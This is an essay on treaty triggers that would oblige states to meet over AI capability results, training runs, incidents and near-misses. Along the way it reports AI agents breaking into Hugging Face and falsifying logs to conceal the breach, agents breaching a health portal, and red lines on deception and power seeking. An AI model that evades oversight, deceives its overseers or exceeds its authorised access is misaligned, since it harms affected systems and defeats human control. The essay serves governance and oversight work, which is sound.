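# Which AI events should oblige treaty parties to meet: capability results, large training runs, incidents and near-misses

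## What a convening trigger is and what it consists of

A convening trigger is an event, defined in a treaty, that obliges the parties to meet or starts the process of calling a meeting. The parties are the states (and sometimes bodies such as the European Union) that have accepted the treaty's obligations. Treaties that need continuing attention usually give their parties a standing assembly, most often called a conference of the parties, which reviews how the treaty is working and can propose changes to it. The assembly normally meets on a fixed schedule, but a convening trigger can also bring the parties together between scheduled meetings. In a treaty on advanced AI, the trigger might be a worrying test result, a very large training run, or an accident that nearly became a disaster.

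### Meetings on a schedule and meetings on request

The parties to the UN climate convention meet every year unless they decide otherwise. UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention* also provides for extraordinary sessions outside the regular schedule. The conference can decide that it needs one, or any party can request one in writing, and the request succeeds if a third of the parties support it within six months. The UN Environment Programme's *Article 6*, the matching provision in the 1985 convention on the ozone layer, sets the same threshold and deadline.

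The Chemical Weapons Convention has a faster procedure. Its members meet for one week a year in The Hague, according to the OPCW, which administers the convention. But Article VIII allows for special, or extraordinary, sessions when the conference decides on one, when the OPCW's Executive Council requests one, or when a member requests one with the support of a third of the membership. A requested session must open within 30 days unless the request specifies another date.

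None of these clauses names an event. A state has to decide that what happened matters, use political capital to request a meeting, and usually find allies. The climate and ozone rules give it six months to find them but set no deadline for the session to open. A convening trigger settles part of the argument over whether to meet before anyone knows whose laboratory the event will embarrass.

Yearly meetings suit a problem whose main quantities change slowly, but AI capability has changed quickly. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (Maslej et al., 2025), Stanford University's annual survey of the field, reports that AI systems solved 4.4% of the problems in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software-repair problems, in 2023 and 71.7% in 2024. A benchmark score is a poor measure of danger, but delegates who had prepared for one conference with the first figure would have arrived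 at the next with a badly wrong picture of what the systems could do. The waiting time also matters, because an event at a random point between two yearly conferences waits six months on average for the next one, and close to twelve if it happens just after a conference ends.

Existing AI diplomacy relies on scheduled meetings, which do not always happen on time. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, report that the main expert group on autonomous weapons met for ten days in 2025, five in March and five in September. The third summit in a separate series on military AI was delayed from September 2025 to February 2026.

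### The six components

Every convening trigger must specify six things: what to monitor, what threshold applies, who sees the evidence first, who decides that the threshold has been crossed, how quickly each step must happen, and what happens next. Suppose, for example, that a treaty's parties have agreed on a standard test of 20 simulated company networks. A developer called Halden runs the test on its new model, and on a Monday its staff find that the model has taken control of seven networks without human help.

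The **indicator** is the quantity or fact being observed, in this case the number of networks the model takes over. It could also be a yes-or-no fact, such as whether a system escaped its test environment. An indicator covers only the danger it tracks, so Halden's result provides evidence about network attacks but almost none about biological weapons.

The **threshold** is the value or description at which the trigger applies. The invented treaty sets it at five networks out of 20. States will argue over such a number, even though it looks technical, because it determines how much of their own activity falls under the treaty. In the autonomous-weapons talks, governments spent much of 2025 debating whether the working description of such weapons should keep the word "lethal". Bruun and colleagues trace disputes of this sort to states' vested interests in a broad or narrow scope for the group's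 work.

The **observer** is whoever sees the event first. In the example, that is Halden's staff, who have good reason to hope the result is a fluke. A treaty binds states, not companies, so each party would need a domestic law requiring developers to report. Halden has three days to notify its country's AI safety institute (called a security institute in some countries), a government body that tests advanced AI models. For other events, the first observer might be the victim of an attack who doesn't know that an AI system was behind it.

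The **determination** is the finding, by a person or body the treaty names, that an event has met the threshold. In the invented treaty, a panel of five testers from different countries makes it. They rerun the test within ten days of the notification and count six networks where Halden counted seven. Both counts are above five, so the discrepancy doesn't change the determination. If the panel had counted four, someone would have needed the authority to decide which result stands. A single official can make a determination quickly but is exposed to pressure. If the parties decide by vote, the trigger turns back into a request procedure.

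Each handover needs its own **deadline**. If only the last one had a deadline, the panel could keep retesting until the next ordinary session. Halden has three days and the panel has ten. The secretariat (the treaty's permanent staff) then has 30 days to open the session, the same period as in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The parties therefore meet no later than day 43.

The **consequence** is what the event sets in motion, and it need not be a full meeting.

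- An alert is a notice to a contact point in each party. It asks for no reply.
- A consultation is a conversation between officials or technical experts, often by video call and within days. It produces no binding decision.
- A full meeting is an extraordinary session, open to all parties and able to adopt whatever decisions the treaty allows.

One event can lead to all three in turn. The institute's notification goes out as an alert on day 3, the parties' experts talk on day 5 while the panel is still testing, and the determination on day 13 makes the session obligatory.

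### The events that could serve as triggers

Halden's test is a dangerous-capability evaluation: a test of whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as carrying out a network attack. Developers run many such tests under a frontier safety framework, a published policy in which a developer names capability levels and the safeguards that each level requires. ("Frontier" AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day.)

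Treaty parties could also base a trigger on a capability jump, a gain in measured capability clearly larger than the recent trend predicts. One measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. For a trigger that applies before anyone can test a model, the parties could use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), that a developer uses to train the model.

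The remaining candidates are events in which something goes wrong. In a serious incident, an AI system contributed to severe harm, though the threshold for a serious incident varies between laws and frameworks. A near-miss caused little or no harm but showed a failure that could have caused severe harm. Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside its authorised scope and those responsible cannot promptly stop or correct it. It can be a serious incident or a near-miss, depending on how much harm the system caused before someone stopped it.

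### Meeting, acting and the cost of being wrong

A treaty could attach a much heavier consequence to Halden's seven networks by obliging Halden's government to halt work on the model at once, with no discussion. That would be a trigger to act. A convening trigger obliges the parties only to meet, and they may then decide to do nothing. The difference in burden between the two directly affects where the threshold should be.

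Any threshold will miss some events that the parties needed to deal with and cause some needless meetings over events that turn out not to matter. Lowering the threshold reduces the number of missed events but increases the number of needless meetings.

Let *N* be the cost of a needless meeting and *M* the harm, net of the cost of meeting, that a meeting would have prevented in a missed event. Let *p* be the probability, given what the indicator shows, that the event is one the parties need to deal with. Staying home has an expected cost of *p* × *M*, and meeting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *N*. Meeting is the cheaper choice whenever

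*p* > *N* / (*N* + *M*).

If, to use invented figures, a needless meeting does 1 unit of harm through travel, staff time and distraction, and a missed event does 99, the parties should meet when there is more than a 1% chance that the event is real. An automatic pause prevents more harm when the danger is real, say 495 units, but a needless one idles a developer for weeks and does, say, 165 units of harm. The same formula then gives a threshold of 25%.

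The same calculation applies to the number of networks. Suppose that over ten years each possible threshold would lead to the errors shown in the table (these figures are also invented), and that the error counts are the same whether the threshold triggers a duty to meet or a pause.

| Threshold, out of 20 networks | False alarms | Missed events | Expected cost, duty to meet | Expected cost, automatic pause |
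|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | 0.1 | 21.9 | 2,029.5 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.3 | 33.7 | 808.5 |
| 15 | 1 | 0.8 | 80.2 | 561.0 |

The figures are meant to be compared within each column. The lowest threshold is best overall for a duty to meet, even though it leads to twelve needless meetings in a decade. If the trigger imposes a pause instead, the highest threshold is best overall, even though it misses eight times as many real events as the lowest.

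The weak point in this argument is the figure of 99, which is based on the assumption that a meeting does some good. If the parties are so divided that a session would prevent only 2 units of harm, the three figures in the meeting column become 12.2, 4.6 and 2.6, and the highest threshold is best. So the case for a sensitive trigger depends on the parties being able to do something useful when they meet. The harm from a false alarm is also unlikely to stay at 1. After several false alarms ministers will send their deputies, and there may be nobody with authority to decide at the session that matters. Graded consequences are a partial remedy, since an alert places almost no burden on the parties and can have a lower threshold than a meeting.

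Automatic action has the clear advantage of speed. If a system is attacking hospitals today, a session on day 43 would come too late, so a treaty might reasonably contain both kinds of trigger, with different thresholds. But a developer has a strong motive to skip a test, or run it badly, if it expects the result to stop its work, and a weaker motive if it expects only a diplomatic meeting.

### The legal position in late 2026

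No treaty that limits frontier AI appears to be in force. General treaties still apply to what people do with AI (the ban on chemical weapons, for example, applies no matter who or what designs them), but none caps the training or capabilities of a model. Bruun and colleagues found that many international conversations on AI and security in 2025 "remained at the exploratory stage". Private groups have drafted stricter treaties, and the United States has announced a channel with China for AI incidents.

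The nearest existing treaty is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. It was drawn up by the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. The Council calls it the first legally binding international treaty on AI and describes it as essentially technology-neutral. It obliges parties to keep AI activities consistent with human rights, and to assess whether certain uses call for a moratorium or a ban. It sets no limit on training compute or capability. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development, except where testing might interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, so much of what a frontier developer does before release would probably fall outside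 it.

The convention is also not in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories, including the United States and the United Kingdom, and one ratification. The European Union ratified on 15 May 2026, following the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080 of 21 April 2026* (2026). The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so the convention still needs all three member-state ratifications. Once it has the required ratifications, a further three months must pass, so it cannot enter into force before February 2027. China has not signed and took no part in drafting the text. It could therefore join only after entry into force, by invitation and with the unanimous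 consent of the parties.

Under Article 23 of the Council of Europe convention, the parties consult "periodically", and the organisation's Secretary General convenes them "whenever necessary". The Secretary General must convene them if the Committee of Ministers (the organisation's governing body) or more than half of the parties request it. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) describes the lack of a timetable as flexibility. It also reads the article more narrowly than its wording, saying that the parties can meet only at the request of a majority of them or of the Committee. On that reading, the Secretary General could not call a meeting alone, which would remove the fastest route to one.

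Of the six components, Article 23 specifies the consequence, which is a full meeting, and who decides. It has no indicator or deadline, and its only threshold is "whenever necessary". Elsewhere, the convention requires parties to exchange information on significant risks, including those that arise in research and in the private sector, but only "as appropriate", and it does not oblige anyone to report a particular event.

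The parties might be able to fill some of these gaps without an amendment, which takes effect only once every party has accepted it. The conference must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within twelve months of the treaty's entry into force, and Article 23 does not appear to prevent those rules from listing events that require a meeting.

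## Proposals for AI emergency preparedness, and what governments have set up

Anyone drafting such a list of events could start with the work of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading computer scientists from China and the West. The participants do not speak for their governments, and their statements are not binding. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, claims in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the organisers' own account, that many governments, including China's, have used the statements in making policy. Zhang is one of the conveners, so he is not a neutral judge of the statements' influence.

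### Red lines, early warnings and tripwires

At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the scientists agreed on five red lines, things that no AI system should do or be able to do. The table paraphrases them from IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and adds a question about each that a treaty drafter would still have to answer.

| Red line | What the scientists would rule out | Open question for a drafter |
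|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | A system able to copy or improve itself, or to create systems as capable as itself, without explicit human approval and assistance | Does routine sign-off on AI-written code count as approval? |
| Power seeking | Actions that unduly increase the system's own power and influence | What is "unduly"? |
| Assisting weapon development | A substantial increase in people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or a breach of the biological or chemical weapons conventions | An increase compared with what other help? |
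| Cyberattacks | A system able to carry out attacks autonomously that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm | How large a loss? |
| Deception | A system able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could or would cross the other lines | How would anyone find out? |

Three of the lines (replication, cyberattacks and deception) concern what a system is able to do, so a tester could in principle detect a crossing before anyone is hurt. The line on power seeking concerns what a system does, so evidence of a crossing comes only after it has acted. A system that had crossed the deception line could look safe on tests for the other four, so a trigger that relied only on test results would be least reliable for the systems that most warranted a meeting.

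The signatories knew that nobody could yet measure the lines properly. They asked for methods to do so before there was a meaningful risk of any line being crossed. They also wanted governments to start immediately by setting up domestic registers of AI models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds, but gave no figure for either threshold. A register is useful for a convening trigger because a government cannot inform other parties of a model it doesn't know about.

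The group met again in Venice from 6 to 8 September 2024 to work out how to enforce the red lines. Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao took part, and the scientists presented their text to policy experts, including former heads of state. The resulting IDAIS statement, *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), first proposes that every state develop a domestic authority able to detect and respond to AI incidents. These authorities would together write a global contingency plan for severe incidents.

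The scientists then proposed Emergency Preparedness Agreements and Institutions. Under these agreements, the domestic authorities would meet and commit to registering models, disclosing information about them, reporting incidents, setting tripwires and preparing contingency plans. A new international body would bring the authorities together and make sure states adopt a minimum set of measures. Over time, it could also set standards for checking compliance, and states could enforce the rules by making access to their markets depend on compliance.

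The Venice plan separately introduces early-warning thresholds, which are levels of capability indicating that a model may cross, or come close to crossing, a red line. A model below the threshold needs only limited testing. Above it, the developer should submit a safety case (a documented argument that the system is safe), and a state could require independent experts to approve that case before the developer trains the model further or deploys it.

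It is somewhat unclear how strict the scientists meant the safety case to be. One version of their statement describes a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, published for the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the meeting, gives a slightly different text that requires the developer to show a low probability of harm in a transparent, explainable way. The first version is harder to use in a treaty because someone would need the authority to declare the scientific community convinced.

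The Venice plan lacks most of the six components of a convening trigger. The scientists did not define "tripwire", which ordinarily means a condition fixed in advance that sets off a response. They specified neither the condition nor the response, and did not say whether a tripwire in one country would oblige the authorities in another to act. They also set no deadlines and named no event that would require the authorities to convene. The authorities would meet to agree on measures and keep them current, as a standing forum does.

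The early-warning threshold comes closer, since it has an indicator (measured capability) and a consequence, but the consequence falls on the developer. If Halden, the invented developer whose model took over seven test networks, worked under the Venice plan, it would face closer scrutiny and have to write a safety case. Other governments would learn of the result only if the disclosure rules covered it. A drafter could fix this by adding a sentence that makes crossing an early-warning threshold a ground for the domestic authorities to consult one another. They are also the right people to talk first, because their staff can interpret a test result and they could hold a video call within days.

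Red lines reached a larger public in September 2025, when more than 300 AI scientists, policymakers and other experts used the UN General Assembly to call for them globally, on chemical, biological and nuclear risks among others (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Chatham House). The signatories of this Global Call for AI Red Lines wanted governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026. At an event held alongside the Assembly, the physicist Anthony Aguirre spoke of "a very strong consensus", according to *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly* in Communications of the ACM. Experts may agree, but that is weak evidence of what governments would sign.

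### Preparing now for an agreement after a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that governments will agree to much before a crisis. They argue that rapid progress may become possible only once the harm from doing nothing is too great to ignore, so states should draft now what they would want to sign after an AI crisis. They draw on the financial crash of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017 and COVID-19. In their account, the response to the financial crash succeeded because the crash hurt all the major powers, capable institutions already existed, the problem was clear, and a few bodies had the authority to act. COVID-19 was also large and urgent, but governments argued over where the virus came from and who was to blame, and few lasting arrangements resulted.

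Three cases can't establish a general rule, and there are probably counterexamples. But the COVID-19 case is directly relevant to how a trigger is worded. If the parties must first agree on who caused an event, they will start arguing over blame before the meeting, which may prevent it. A threshold that depends only on what happened ("an AI system gained access to a hospital network without authorisation") lets them meet while the cause is still in dispute.

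The first recommendation from Wilkinson and colleagues is a set of "off-the-shelf" treaties, with the central obligations fixed in advance and modules that states can adapt to each crisis. Their model is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down a family of refrigerant gases. American officials led the drafting of a full text years before other governments were ready to accept one. The AI treaties would include pre-agreed red lines, and crossing one would activate protocols such as threat reporting when somebody uses AI to design a biological weapon. Wilkinson and colleagues think existing international bodies, including the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, could keep such protocols ready without a comprehensive treaty. Governments could then try out a trigger on a small scale before making it binding.

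The Chatham House proposal would also give AI safety institutes a formal crisis mandate and the money to carry it out. The institutes already test models together and have agreements with frontier developers that give them access other public bodies lack, but they mostly do research and give advice. Under the proposal, their international network would host rapid-response teams of technical experts. Wilkinson and colleagues think teams drawn from allied countries are the most feasible start, and they suggest building on groups such as the EU, the G7 or the "Five Eyes" intelligence partnership. China belongs to none of these, so it would have little reason to accept an allied team's determination, even if the team diagnosed the incident well.

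Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to hold domestic contingency powers that come into force automatically under pre-defined "trigger" conditions. A government could then demand data quickly, temporarily restrict a system's operation, and open international channels, all under judicial limits and strict transparency rules. This is the closest the Chatham House paper comes to a convening trigger, because a domestic event would lead directly to contact with other governments. However, each government would write its own conditions, and one that didn't want to alert others could set them very high. A treaty might instead make the use of emergency powers a reason to meet. Everyone can see when a government has used such powers, but a government would then have a motive to avoid using them when it should.

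### Meetings and emergencies in the draft treaties

Private drafters of AI treaties have written rules for meetings and rules for emergencies, but have not linked the two. The draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation that wants to prevent the early creation of superintelligent AI, provides for yearly sessions of the parties and special sessions "as required". It also lets the treaty's agency pause a training run that shows worrying capabilities. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil propose a yearly review of the thresholds, together with emergency response plans. Scholefield and co-authors would allow AI safety institutes to order pauses. All three proposals also set limits or thresholds on training compute.

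None of these provisions names an event that obliges the parties to meet. MIRI's "as required", like "whenever necessary" in the Council of Europe's convention, does not specify which events count. A yearly review happens on a schedule, and the powers to pause are for taking action, which needs stronger evidence than calling a meeting.

An easy improvement would be to make every pause order trigger a meeting as well. Each order has a date and an author, so nobody could dispute that it was issued, and the parties would surely want to discuss it. But if pause orders were the only trigger, the threshold for a required meeting would be as high as the threshold for a pause. The parties would not have to meet over ambiguous results that fall short of a pause, which are the cases where a meeting that takes little effort is most likely to be worthwhile.

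### The channel between Washington and Beijing

In March 2026 Wilkinson and colleagues wrote that competition between the United States and China had halted discussions on global AI governance. In Beijing in May, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed an official dialogue on AI but did not formalise it, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. In July, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide the breach by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

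On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York, then told reporters that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. He did not explain how it would work. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the next day that the Americans had left chip export controls out of the proposal and that Beijing had not said whether it accepted. According to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, which draws on Reuters, one government might, for example, warn the other of a rogue AI system it had detected anywhere in the world, or explain that one of its own autonomous systems had done something that could look like an attack.

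The two presidents met in Washington a few days later and accepted the idea in outline. On 25 September the White House released a fact sheet announcing a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits that would next meet by November. The fact sheet called AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese foreign ministry described the same two outcomes. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that neither government had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what notice each side would owe the other. The investor Stephen Wu asked in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash, and who would sit at each end of the line.

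*玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, identified the same gaps and proposed an agenda for the US-China AI dialogue in November. It drew on conversations with people close to the Chinese negotiators. The two sides would first agree on what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. They would then decide which events to report, how soon and with what information, and what should follow if one side fails to report. This agenda covers nearly everything needed to define a trigger for convening. The commentary also gave a reason for reporting unrelated to averting war, which is that without notifications nobody can build up the cases needed to learn how the risk is changing.

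Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. According to a preview in The Straits Times, they would try to bring the hotline closer to operation, and Bessent had said he expected an exchange of good practice on testing advanced models before release. The two sides' public statements were more general. Both pledged greater cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese readout cited in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Xi called for closer coordination against safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

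Bessent reported the most specific result, telling CNBC on 20 November that both presidents wanted a human involved in any major military operation. According to the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he presented this as one of the main achievements of the trip. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that the understanding appears in no written statement from the talks. It also concerns how armed forces use AI, so it would not help officials in either capital decide when to contact the other about a civilian developer's runaway agent.

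The detailed work was therefore left to the officials' dialogue. The Taiwanese outlet UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had set its next round for the 27th, apparently of November, with He and Bessent's earlier session counting as the first. In a Caixin opinion piece of 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposed that the dialogue also cover what developers must do before they release a system.

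As announced, the channel provides only for alerts. It has no agreed threshold or deadline, so each government decides for itself whether to send a message. That is still more than Wilkinson and colleagues might have expected without a catastrophe. The July break-in was embarrassing and showed a serious failure of control, but it was not a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. It was also not clearly the cause of the channel, since the two presidents had discussed a dialogue two months earlier. But the sequence gives some reason to think that near-misses can prompt governments to take small steps, and a treaty need not assume that only disasters will bring them to a meeting.

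### Which incidents would count

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, three analysts describe the incidents they expect the channel to cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the two sides to concentrate on incidents that cause severe physical or economic damage. His example is an AI system that attacks a hospital's computers by accident and forces it to close. His Brookings colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. She says both countries' leaders should hear quickly about any incident that touches nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

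The events of the summer show how much the choice matters. The break-in at Hugging Face, an American company, meets Triolo's description. It probably doesn't meet Chan's, because an intrusion into a model-sharing platform is much less serious than closing a hospital. Sisson's first category would include it, along with many smaller surprises that researchers see in their work, so her scheme would need a severity threshold before anyone could use it. The breach of the Australian portal falls outside Triolo's wording because it happened in neither country, a gap that a multilateral treaty would not have.

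Chan's threshold would produce the fewest false alarms, but it would be met only after harm had occurred. Triolo's would be met earlier and relies on a fact that an investigator can often establish from server logs, though not always, since some agents have falsified their logs. Triolo's version looks like the better starting point for an alert, but it may be too sensitive for an extraordinary session if agents enter systems they shouldn't as often as they did in 2026.

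Triolo adds that, in every version, both governments would need domestic rules obliging major AI companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on a threshold for telling each other. They would also need technical staff, perhaps in existing safety institutes. The observer problem applies here too, since a hotline between two finance officials is no use if neither has heard about the incident.

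Military incidents require much faster procedures than any assembly can offer. In The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University consider an AI system that interferes with a nuclear command network, leaving one government only minutes to decide whether the other has attacked it. Sisson would give only humans the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other side's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposes a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control," so that the two countries don't use the phrase for different degrees of autonomy. Joe Biden and Xi had already endorsed human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons in November 2024.

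A treaty could require that whenever such a military hotline is used over an AI incident, experts consult within a set number of days, once the danger has passed. The link between the call and the consultation would have to be loose enough that officers don't hesitate to use the line.

### The objections of Washington and Beijing

Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. His stated reason is the race with China. In a CBS interview quoted in Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026), he said he doesn't mind guardrails but does not want to end up in second place. In a September essay calling for a slowdown on safety grounds, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, also wrote that a Chinese lead would pose a grave danger. Wilkinson and colleagues offer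 a more structural explanation, which is that the United States has no incentive to tie itself to an international agreement because it hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home if it chooses.

These objections are stronger against limits on development than against a duty to meet, which by itself does not control or stifle anything. Trump's own Treasury Secretary proposed the incident channel, and the president has said different things on different days. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which he said that both he and Xi want regulations. An opponent of treaties can fairly reply that a duty to meet can lead to limits. Once ministers have gathered over an alarming test result, they will be under pressure to restrict something, and the United States has the most to lose because it has the leading developers.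 No treaty wording will remove that risk for Washington, but a drafter can reduce it by stating that a session creates no obligation to adopt any measure.

The Chinese government says it takes AI safety seriously, but it has resisted measures that could stop it from catching up. Chinese officials suspect that talk of a coordinated slowdown would serve to hold their companies back. Wilkinson and colleagues add that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential training processes and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model).

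How much this second objection matters depends on the trigger. If the trigger is an intrusion that the victim can see, nobody has to open up a model. If it is the result of a dangerous-capability evaluation, the other parties will want some assurance that the developer ran the test honestly, which may require access to the model. The Venice scientists proposed funding research into verification methods that would let a state check a developer's claims without exposing the developer's secrets. They noted that trusted verification had made earlier international agreements possible despite geopolitical tension. Their hope is reasonable, but a treaty that depended on such methods would have to wait for them. Beijing might be more willing to accept a threshold set at the frontier, because American models will usually reach it first as long as they lead.

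Companies have their own reasons to withhold information. Chan told AFP that Chinese laboratories are afraid to reveal things that might hurt their reputation abroad. In October, outside investigators reported that a fleet of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent had been seeking information from a map app. Tencent's AI division acknowledged some unintended browsing, said it came from evaluations of other companies' models, and denied any deliberate targeting. If a treaty relied on developers' goodwill, its parties would probably learn of such events late, if at all, which supports Triolo's insistence on domestic reporting laws. Triolo also thinks how long the US–China channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information, and the same would be true of a treaty's secretariat.

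The broader complaint that red lines would stop innovation came up at the UN event in September 2025. Aguirre replied that unregulated development is not the same as progress, and he pointed to nuclear diplomacy as proof that rivals can agree to avoid the worst outcomes. His first point is sound, but it leaves open how much useful work a given red line would prevent. The nuclear comparison is weaker because, according to the Venice scientists, states still needed research before they could check one another's claims about AI.

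Some sceptics doubt that governments can go much further. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, believes the September results may be close to the most that the relationship can bear, although he values the dialogue as a way to build confidence. Chan thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. If they are right, a convening trigger will have to come from small additions to existing arrangements, such as an agreed definition of an incident and a promise to talk within a few days of any notification.

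Other disputes could disrupt even this limited arrangement. Officials held the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade consultations, as China's commerce ministry confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), and prepared for the next round through the same consultations. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing protested. The trade truce between the two countries runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If it collapses, either government could suspend the AI talks along with the rest of the trade consultations, leaving no open channel for an incident in the following weeks unless the two sides had agreed beforehand to keep it open.

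## Triggers based on dangerous-capability evaluations

The channel between Washington and Beijing carries reports of incidents, so it gives notice only after something has gone wrong. A dangerous-capability evaluation can warn earlier, sometimes before anyone outside the developer has used the model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an American non-profit that tests AI models, lists twelve developers with published frontier safety frameworks and finds that they share the idea of a capability threshold. A treaty could adopt those thresholds, but its drafters would first need to know how evaluation results are produced and who can influence them.

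### From a test to a declared level

A result like Halden's seven networks comes at the end of a chain of choices, and Halden makes most of them.

The company starts by choosing a threat. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers to write detailed scenarios that cover the attacker, the techniques, the stages of the attack and the likely damage, then look for the stages where AI would help most. For Halden, that might be a criminal gang that can break into one office computer but can't spread through the rest of the network. Tests built on that scenario won't reveal a danger that nobody thought of. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. It doesn't track nuclear weapons as closely, partly because nobody can study them fully without classified information. A treaty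 body could contribute a lot to the choice of threats without access to a model, since the parties can agree on their own list and some of them employ weapons experts.

Halden's staff then build tasks that approximate the threat. They can have the model attack a simulated network, but they can't release a pathogen, so biology tests rely on substitutes. OpenAI's biology tests cover five stages, from the first idea to release, and include questions such as how to fix a failing laboratory process. Tasks also become less reliable over time, because later models may have seen published solutions during training. A treaty body could keep a private set of tasks and replace them regularly. That would be expensive, but it wouldn't require the developer to reveal anything.

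Testers next try to draw out the model's best performance, which they call elicitation. Halden's staff decide how long the model may work, how much computing power it gets and which scaffold it uses, meaning the software that lets it run commands, keep notes and try again. OpenAI tries to match what a determined attacker could achieve, so it tests with the strongest settings, the best available scaffold and a version of the model that almost never refuses. An outside panel can repeat this step only if Halden provides such a version or lets the panel's staff work on its premises. Beijing's objection to outside access would be strongest at this step.

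Scoring is simple when the test is whether a model controls a network, but harder when a biologist has to judge whether the model's advice would have worked. A panel could check the scores from complete logs without running the model.

OpenAI compares the scores with "indicative thresholds", which it sets in advance as signs that a model may have reached a capability level. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "alert thresholds" to warn when a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Both resemble the early-warning thresholds in the Venice scientists' plan. However, Google DeepMind can respond to an alert by changing the alert threshold if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. Changing a threshold that triggers too early may be sensible, but a treaty should require the company to report the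 alert first.

Even after a high score, declaring a level is partly a judgement, made by employees of the company that will bear the resulting burden. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the scores with other evidence and can ask for more, such as expert testing or laboratory studies. It then decides whether the model has crossed the threshold and recommends safeguards, which the company's leaders can approve or reject. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

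A treaty could replace that judgement with a panel's determination, as in Halden's case. It could also avoid the judgement by tying an alert or a consultation to the indicative threshold. The second option would trigger earlier and leave less to argue about, but developers would have to tell their governments their indicative thresholds.

Companies also run these tests at different times. Google DeepMind does its full assessment before a new model's first external release and lighter checks on later versions. OpenAI's framework also covers AI agents that only its own staff use, if they are substantially more capable than earlier systems. A treaty that relied on pre-release tests could miss a dangerous model that a company kept for itself.

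Public bodies already take part in some of this testing, but only when developers agree to it. OpenAI promised in August 2026 to test its Astra model with government agencies. When Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, it said it was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for giving it access to models before release, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model*. A treaty would have to make such access compulsory, at least for models near a threshold. Otherwise, a developer could withdraw access when a result became awkward.

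### What the top levels mean at three companies

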